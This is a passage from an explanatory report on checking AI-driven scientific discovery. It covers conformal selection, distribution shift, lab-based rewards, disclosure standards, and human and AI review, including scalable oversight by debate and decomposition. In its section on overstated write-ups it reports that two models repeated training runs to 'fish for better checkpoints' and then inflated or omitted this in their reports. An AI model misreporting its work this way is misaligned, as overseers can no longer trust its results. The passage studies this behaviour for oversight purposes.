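
### Choosing a shortlist with a limited share of errors

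A chemist may care less about the whole list than about which crystals to make. A model that is right 90% of the time can still be wrong about most of the candidates it recommends. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show this with molecules tested against HIV, only 3% of which were active. When they selected the molecules that a standard method labelled active with 90% confidence, about 80% of those selected were inactive. The 90% was an average over all the molecules, most of which were easy to recognize as inactive.

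Jin and Candès's own method, conformal selection, limits the expected share of false candidates on the shortlist. It needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of candidates with known outcomes. Each new candidate then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration failures that score at least as high) / (1 + size of calibration set)

A low p-value means that few known failures scored as well as the candidate. The program ranks the m candidates from lowest p-value to highest and compares the k-th p-value with a limit of q × k / m, where q is the allowed share of false candidates. It shortlists every candidate down to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

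In this invented example, the calibration set has 99 crystals, there are 10 candidates, and q is 10%:

| Rank | Calibration failures scoring at least as high | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The remaining three candidates also exceed their limits, so the program selects the top five. The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the procedure. A single list can have a higher rate, since one false crystal in a list of five is 20%.

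A small calibration set can prevent the method from selecting any candidates. With 99 calibration crystals, no p-value can be below 0.01, so if there were 10,000 candidates instead of 10, the program would have to select at least 1,000 of them or none. Kang and colleagues had a similar problem with a calibration set of 595 crystals, only 32 of them stable. They used a stricter version of the method, whose guarantee is meant to hold for the particular calibration set used, and it selected nothing even when they allowed 20% of the list to be false.

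The method works with any score, but a better score gives a longer list of candidates. Kang and colleagues found that potentials with almost identical benchmark results could differ about ninefold in the number selected.

### How optimization breaks the guarantees

Both statistical methods require the tested crystals to resemble the ones they are used to judge. A search tends to break this condition because it moves into new chemistry.

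Kang and colleagues measured the effect on WBM, a collection built in five rounds of element swaps and used in the Matbench Discovery benchmark. They calibrated conformal selection on the first two rounds and applied it to the last two. The share of false selections exceeded the 10% limit for 20 of 25 potentials, but the excess was statistically significant for only eight.

Researchers can try to correct for the difference without new tests. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) weights each calibration case by how common its kind is in the new population relative to the old one. *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) points out that most design algorithms provide no formula for this ratio, so researchers have to estimate it. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for AI-generated molecules, estimates it from four numbers per molecule, so it cannot correct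 for differences that those numbers leave out.

In Kang and colleagues' test, weighting raised the number of potentials with a significant excess from 8 to 15. Testing 100 to 500 random crystals from the later rounds brought all 25 potentials within the limit.

The same pattern held for the 8,000 new candidates. DFT results for 1,984 of them, chosen at random, showed that 5.7% were stable, but forecasts calibrated on older data had been too high by 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points. After recalibration on 595 of the random results, the forecasts' errors on the rest were small enough to be due to chance.

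Reinforcement learning can change the population much more. Suppose 10% of a generator's accepted crystals are worthless repackings of known elements and 60% of the others are real discoveries, for an overall success rate of 54%. If training raises the share of repackings to 60%, the success rate falls to 24%, and the old estimate no longer applies. Reweighting the old sample cannot correct the estimate if that sample contained no repackings. The team has to stop training, draw a new random sample from the final accepted crystals and test those.

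### Dividing a fixed number of laboratory tests

Testing the top-ranked candidates yields the most discoveries, while testing random accepted ones shows how good the whole list is. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 crystals, and that half of the top-ranked candidates would work but only 20% of all accepted ones would:

| Top-ranked tests | Random tests | Expected discoveries | Likely range for the whole list's success rate |
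|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50 | unknown |
| 70 | 30 | 41 | 10–37% |
| 50 | 50 | 35 | 11–33% |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 13–29% |

The first 30 random tests reduce the number of discoveries by nine and give a rough estimate where there was none. Another 20 reduce it by six more and narrow the estimate's range only slightly. A split near 70 to 30 therefore seems reasonable here, and prediction-powered inference could narrow the range further. If all 30 random tests failed, the 3/n rule would put the success rate below about 10%.

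Random tests also produce the records of failure that synthesizability classifiers lack. The team can favour promising crystals within the random part, as long as every accepted crystal has a known chance of selection and the analysis corrects for it.

Kang and colleagues divided their DFT calculations in a similar way, with 100 for the top-ranked candidates, where the success rate was 98%, and 2,000 for random ones, where it was 5.7%. The 98% describes only the top-ranked candidates, so a report that gave it alone could easily mislead readers about the other 7,900 candidates.

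### Experiment as the reward

Some companies want to replace the simulator with the laboratory. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the launch statement of Periodic Labs, a start-up co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk. The company plans to build AI scientists and automated laboratories for them to run, and its goals include finding new superconductors. It expects the laboratories to produce negative results that researchers seldom publish.

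a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*, written by one of the company's investors, describes robots that mix and heat powders, and argues that "nature becomes the reinforcement learning environment". Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* suggests that experiments could return an "unambiguous verdict" with no simulator involved. In October 2026, 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) carried the view of Periodic's Liam Fedus that AI should move into the laboratory after its successes in mathematics. These statements describe what the company intends. Judging whether the approach works would take a count of the compounds it has attempted, made and confirmed.

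Synthesizing a material in a furnace tests it without relying on an approximate functional, and any competing phase can form, even one that no database lists. But the A-Lab dispute shows that the result can be ambiguous, because a person or a program has to interpret the measurement.

Even rare measurement errors matter when discoveries are rarer. Suppose one attempted compound in 1,000 is a new superconductor, the laboratory detects 90% of these, and 1% of the other samples give a false signal, perhaps because they contain a known superconductor as an impurity. Then 10,000 attempts would produce nine real detections and about 100 false ones. A system rewarded for these detections would mostly learn to make the impurity. Repeating the same measurement would not help, but a different kind of measurement might.

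A failed synthesis is also ambiguous, because the first recipe sometimes fails even for a known compound, as happened to Bassen and colleagues. A reward based on first attempts would penalize some good compounds because the recipe was wrong.

Experiments are also slow. At the speed of its original run, the A-Lab would need more than six years to test as many crystals as Prakash and colleagues' program scored in eight hours. Laboratories have become faster and a company can run many in parallel, but models trained on experiments will still have far fewer results to learn from.

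*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes the same difficulty in biomedicine, where experimental feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. In mathematics, by contrast, a program can often check a candidate solution almost immediately and with very little computation. Periodic and similar companies will therefore probably still need simulations to choose what to make, and errors in those simulations will affect which compounds reach the furnace.

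### Matching checks to failures

The table shows how each check deals with the three ways a simulator can go wrong:

| Check | Wrong energy | Right energy, wrong question | Incomplete reference set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on scores | Catches very large errors | Misses | Catches some large gaps | Almost none |
| Abstention on sparse hulls | Misses | Misses | Catches obvious gaps | Gives up unexplored chemistry |
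| Filling in the hull | Misses | Misses | Catches | More calculations or data |
| Comparing potentials or functionals | Catches errors they don't share | Misses | Misses | Low for potentials, higher for functionals |
| DFT kept out of the reward | Catches the potential's own errors | Misses | Misses | Hours per crystal |
| Automated failure search | Finds kinds of error, not their frequency | Mostly misses | Misses | Expert time |
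| Disorder-aware matching | Misses | Catches some disorder | Catches known compounds listed in another form | Low |
| Random laboratory tests | Catches | Catches | Catches missing phases that form | Days per crystal |

Random laboratory tests cover the most, but they don't show which of the three failures caused a bad result or whether a compound is new. The table omits the statistical methods because they can only detect failures that show up in the test results they use. For example, conformal selection calibrated on DFT results limits the share of crystals that DFT would reject, but it doesn't show how many a chemist could make.

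### What a discovery claim should disclose

Readers can judge a claim only if they know which checks the candidates passed. A team should disclose at least four things:

| Disclosure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The functional, any corrections and any learned potential | PBE and r2SCAN disagree about which form of lithium boride is more stable |
| The database behind the hull, its date and the number of nearby competing phases | A fuller hull reduced 98 stable crystals to 52 |
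| The reference set for novelty, the matching tolerances and the treatment of disorder | Microsoft's tantalum-chromium oxide was close to a disordered compound from the 1970s |
| How many candidates the team tested, how it chose them and how many failed | Successes without failures give no success rate |

If the team optimized against a verifier, it should also say which verifier it used and whether any of the final checks influenced the reward or the choice of design.

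News coverage can easily omit failures. In covering ElementsClaw, 赵 reported the four confirmed superconductors but not the failure of Zr₂VRe₃, which the paper describes. Four successes in at least five attempts is still a good result, but the team chose those compounds individually, so their success rate can't be applied to the 68,000 candidates.

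## Human and AI reviewers of automated science

Disclosure helps only if somebody has time to read it and knows enough to judge it. At ten minutes an entry, a chemist working 2,000 hours a year would need about 32 years to read the 384,870 entries on GNoME's list of crystals when Cheetham and Seshadri audited it. Searching the literature for each one would take far longer. Overseers can avoid this bottleneck with a verifier so reliable that nobody needs to read what it accepts, or with AI systems that can do the reviewing.

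### What an exact verifier settles

Mathematics has an exact verifier in the proof checker Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about functions closely connected to the prime numbers. Scott Aaronson (2026) puts the proof's length at 17.4 million lines of Lean code in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read it. Mathematicians can still rely on the proof if someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended conjecture.

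Rerunning a simulator doesn't correct its errors. PBE returns the same wrong energy each time it is run on the same crystal. A formal proof about DFT results, like Basu and Chakraborty's certificates, is only as reliable as its assumptions about DFT.

Lean does not determine whether a theorem is important or what it means for anyone's work. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a case from earlier in the month it was published. The conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns low-degree polynomials that take bits as input and have outputs between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if the output varies appreciably, at least one input bit must have a noticeable influence on it. The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. A classical program can therefore imitate the algorithm on most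 inputs by looking up the most influential bit, then the next, until the answer hardly depends on the rest.

The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture using an internal Claude model. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote about it, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had worked through it. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out one type of quantum speedup, for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this type didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring numbers, for example.

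People must also judge novelty and credit. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that only some had Lean certificates and that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had spent years on one of the problems, the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Readers use citations to work out which ideas are new, so irrelevant ones can leave a proof's debt to earlier work unclear even when the proof is certainly correct.

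### How well AI models judge research

An AI reviewer could read GNoME's whole list quickly, but its judgements might be unreliable. The best measurement of this so far comes from AI safety research, which also usually lacks an exact verifier. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had reported strong confidence after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

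The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researcher's preference 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the lowest-scoring model matched it about 41% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would match the researcher's preference 77% of the time, based on scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one who set the label. With only 92 pairs of proposals, Fable 5's true rate could be from about 50% to 70%, and the range should be wider because some proposals appear in several pairs. Every other model scored within the range expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5, which was released after Fable 5.

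Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 did better with more computing, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

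*TASTE* measures how well models agree with researchers, who often disagreed with each other. Before discussion and filtering, two researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time. They spent an average of about six minutes on each proposal before the discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Instead of asking people, *TastyBench* tests whether models can predict how quickly a paper will collect citations. Models did badly at this too, but *TastyBench* says citations are probably a flawed measure of good research.

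These results are a reason not to let a model decide which discoveries matter. They don't show that AI systems would be poor reviewers of crystals, because choosing a promising research direction is largely a matter of judgement, while a search for an earlier report of a compound has a checkable answer.

### When the write-up overstates the result

A reviewer who reads only the final write-up may also have too little evidence to judge the work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-written method that neither model had seen.

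Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training and excluded gains that did not come from the method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Yet both write-ups reported inflated results. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. The best score from ten equally good runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The same selection effect occurs in a large crystal search.

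Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods' mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms did little or came from existing work. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating, but they had to check each result themselves. The evidence was in the transcripts, so a reviewer of automated science needs the record of every run, including those the write-up leaves out.

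Another approach is to find judges who already know the problem well. In the two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents worked for six days on the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Better-informed judges would be hard to find, but the method needs a new team of specialists for every question.

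### Debate, critique and decomposition

Scalable oversight research offers several ways to help a judge who knows less than the AI systems being judged. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In critique, one system looks for flaws in another's work. Decomposition splits a hard question into parts that are each easier to check.

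Debate has worked best when the judge can check the evidence the debaters cite. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a story the judge could not read, while a program marked which of their quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also found a benefit on such tasks, but mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

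Debate may become less effective as the debaters become more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates that when an AI system is 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer, oversight succeeds about 52% of the time through debate and 9 to 14% of the time in three other oversight games. A chess player with a 400-point advantage would score about ten times as many points as the opponent.

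TASTE provides some evidence about discussion between people. The table shows how often researchers agreed with others who had not been part of their discussion:

| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Judging by the table, most of that increase seems to have come from filtering. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, and the rise among confident researchers is small enough to be due to chance.

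Their transcripts help explain this. About a third of the disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, the text was confusing, or a researcher did not know of earlier work. A debater can resolve those by pointing to the right passage. Another 44% came from different expectations about what an experiment would show or different views of what matters, which more argument is unlikely to settle.

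#### Could debate have exposed the tantalum-chromium oxide?

Microsoft's tantalum-chromium oxide, which closely resembles a disordered compound from the 1970s, is a fair test of debate. One debater would claim that the compound was new because no recorded crystal had the same composition and ordered structure. The other would have to find the structure reported in 1972, rotate it by 90 degrees, and show that the two crystals' repeating units (unit cells) differ in size by less than 1%. A judge with no training in crystallography could confirm this with a short program.

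The first debater could reply that the known compound has one chromium atom per tantalum atom, while the prediction has two. To answer that, the second debater would need published evidence that the two metals mix in this structure over a wide range of proportions. The judge would then have to decide whether an untried proportion counts as new, so the two sides should agree on a definition of "new" before they start.

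All of this evidence was in the literature, so two AI debaters with access to it probably could have exposed the compound. Human reviewers had the same opportunity, but Microsoft's referee raised only the general problem with the novelty check, and apparently nobody pointed to the 1972 compound. A debater would need to look for a specific counterexample, and AI systems could feasibly do this for every candidate.

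Debate could not have settled what the laboratory actually made. A debater could point out the physically impossible values in the team's published model, but Juelsholt's alternative is also uncertain, so the judge would need an independent measurement of the sample's composition.

The method is also one-sided, because a single earlier report can refute a claim of novelty but a failed search does not prove it. If the debaters had searched only the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, they would have missed the 1978 report of Cr₂MoO₆, another of Microsoft's targets.

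#### Splitting the question into parts

Decomposition would split the review of the same case into separate checks. One reviewer could look for earlier reports with the same elements. A second could treat similar metals as one element and search again, as Yamazaki and colleagues' program already does. A third could check whether the diffraction pattern contains the peaks that ordering would cause.

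Small errors add up when a verdict depends on many checks. If a reviewer judges each of ten parts correctly 95% of the time, all ten judgments will be right only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A Lean proof can be reliable even with millions of lines because the chance of error at each one is practically zero. A checklist can also omit the question that matters, just as the A-Lab's software could not identify a phase that was missing from its list.

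According to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the A-Lab's team has since published a method that sends ambiguous diffraction results to a human expert. This uses limited expert time sensibly, as long as the software can recognize which results are ambiguous. Okuno and colleagues' automated critic, which searches for failures in learned potentials, also leaves the final decision to an expert. If a critic raised objections faster than people could check them, checking them would become the new bottleneck.

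#### Errors that both debaters share

None of these methods can expose an error shared by all the evidence. For Na₂CN₂, PBE and three potentials that imitate it all favour the same false structure. If two debaters disagreed about the structure and could use only those four models as evidence, the debater who was right would lose. The judge might even become more confident in the wrong answer after seeing it survive a challenge.

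This happens because debate rewards a debater for pointing out flaws the judge can confirm. If the judge can check claims only with PBE, the judge cannot confirm an error in PBE itself. The losing debater could still argue that PBE is sometimes unreliable for structures like this one. That might justify doubt, but the judge still would not know which structure is more stable.

The debater would need evidence from elsewhere. For Na₂CN₂, chemists have measured the structure, and the other functionals that Marcial and colleagues tried all rank it correctly. A crystal that hasn't been made has no measured structure, so a debate could at most identify which calculation or experiment would settle the disagreement. If the debaters never disagree because they both trust the same simulator, the debate won't do even that.

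### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A dispute in biology shows that novelty can be just as hard to establish without a simulator. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, a bacterial system now the basis of gene editing, first attracted attention as an unusual repeated sequence in bacterial DNA. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for something similar. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), they identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed these to 20 for further study.

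The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre objected that the finding was not new. He says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude, according to *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026). He also said the finding matched his team's work at the University of Copenhagen, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

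Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations with Claude, which Anthropic denies. If the denial is right, the agents may have found the pattern independently, but a rediscovery is still not new to science. Comparing Mestre's dated records with Anthropic's result could show who found it first. Determining whether Claude found it independently would require Anthropic's training data and the full record of the search.

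Other biologists disputed whether the finding was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the agents found a repeating pattern around an enzyme that was already known. The biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding odd clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what they do. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) acknowledges that the system's function is unknown but calls the work a major advance because the AI did most of it on its own.

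These positions are partly compatible, because Bassi is praising the method while Harrington is judging the result. MIT Technology Review takes a similar middle view, that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is real scientific work and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. Laboratory experiments on the system's function would answer Harrington's objection but not Mestre's.

### Incentives to announce large counts

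Companies gain more attention from a discovery than from a useful shortlist. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to outdo each other, which gives neither much reason to adopt the higher standard that Harrington proposes. In materials science, the least demanding check produces the largest count of materials. GNoME's announcement led with 2.2 million crystals rather than the 381,000 that remained on the hull.

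An overstated count mostly harms other people, and the harm comes late. Chemists may spend days trying to make a compound that a program accepted in milliseconds. The A-Lab's team withdrew its claim of novelty more than two years after the original article. Speed adds to the problem. Ben Savitzky, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told Dairaghi in 2024 that the push to work faster "is what's causing a lot of errors".

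Low screening costs can encourage the same confusion. Joseph Montoya's team at the Toyota Research Institute spent about $2.50 on electricity for each compound it identified. That figure excludes the cost of the computers and all the laboratory work.

Rough lists can still be worth publishing. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years, so even modestly better guidance on where to look is valuable. Suppose one in 1,000 untested combinations of elements would yield a new compound, compared with one in 20 entries on a list. The list would cut the expected number of attempts per success from 1,000 to 20, even though 95% of its entries are wrong.

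A company that calls every entry on that list a discovery is wrong about 95% of them. Calling them candidates and publishing the one-in-20 estimate would let chemists decide which are worth trying to make. Cubuk's more modest account of GNoME's purpose is consistent with calling them candidates. Das reserves the word "discovery" for a material that somebody has conceived, made and validated. By that standard, a company could still announce 381,000 candidates, but it would have to count its discoveries separately.
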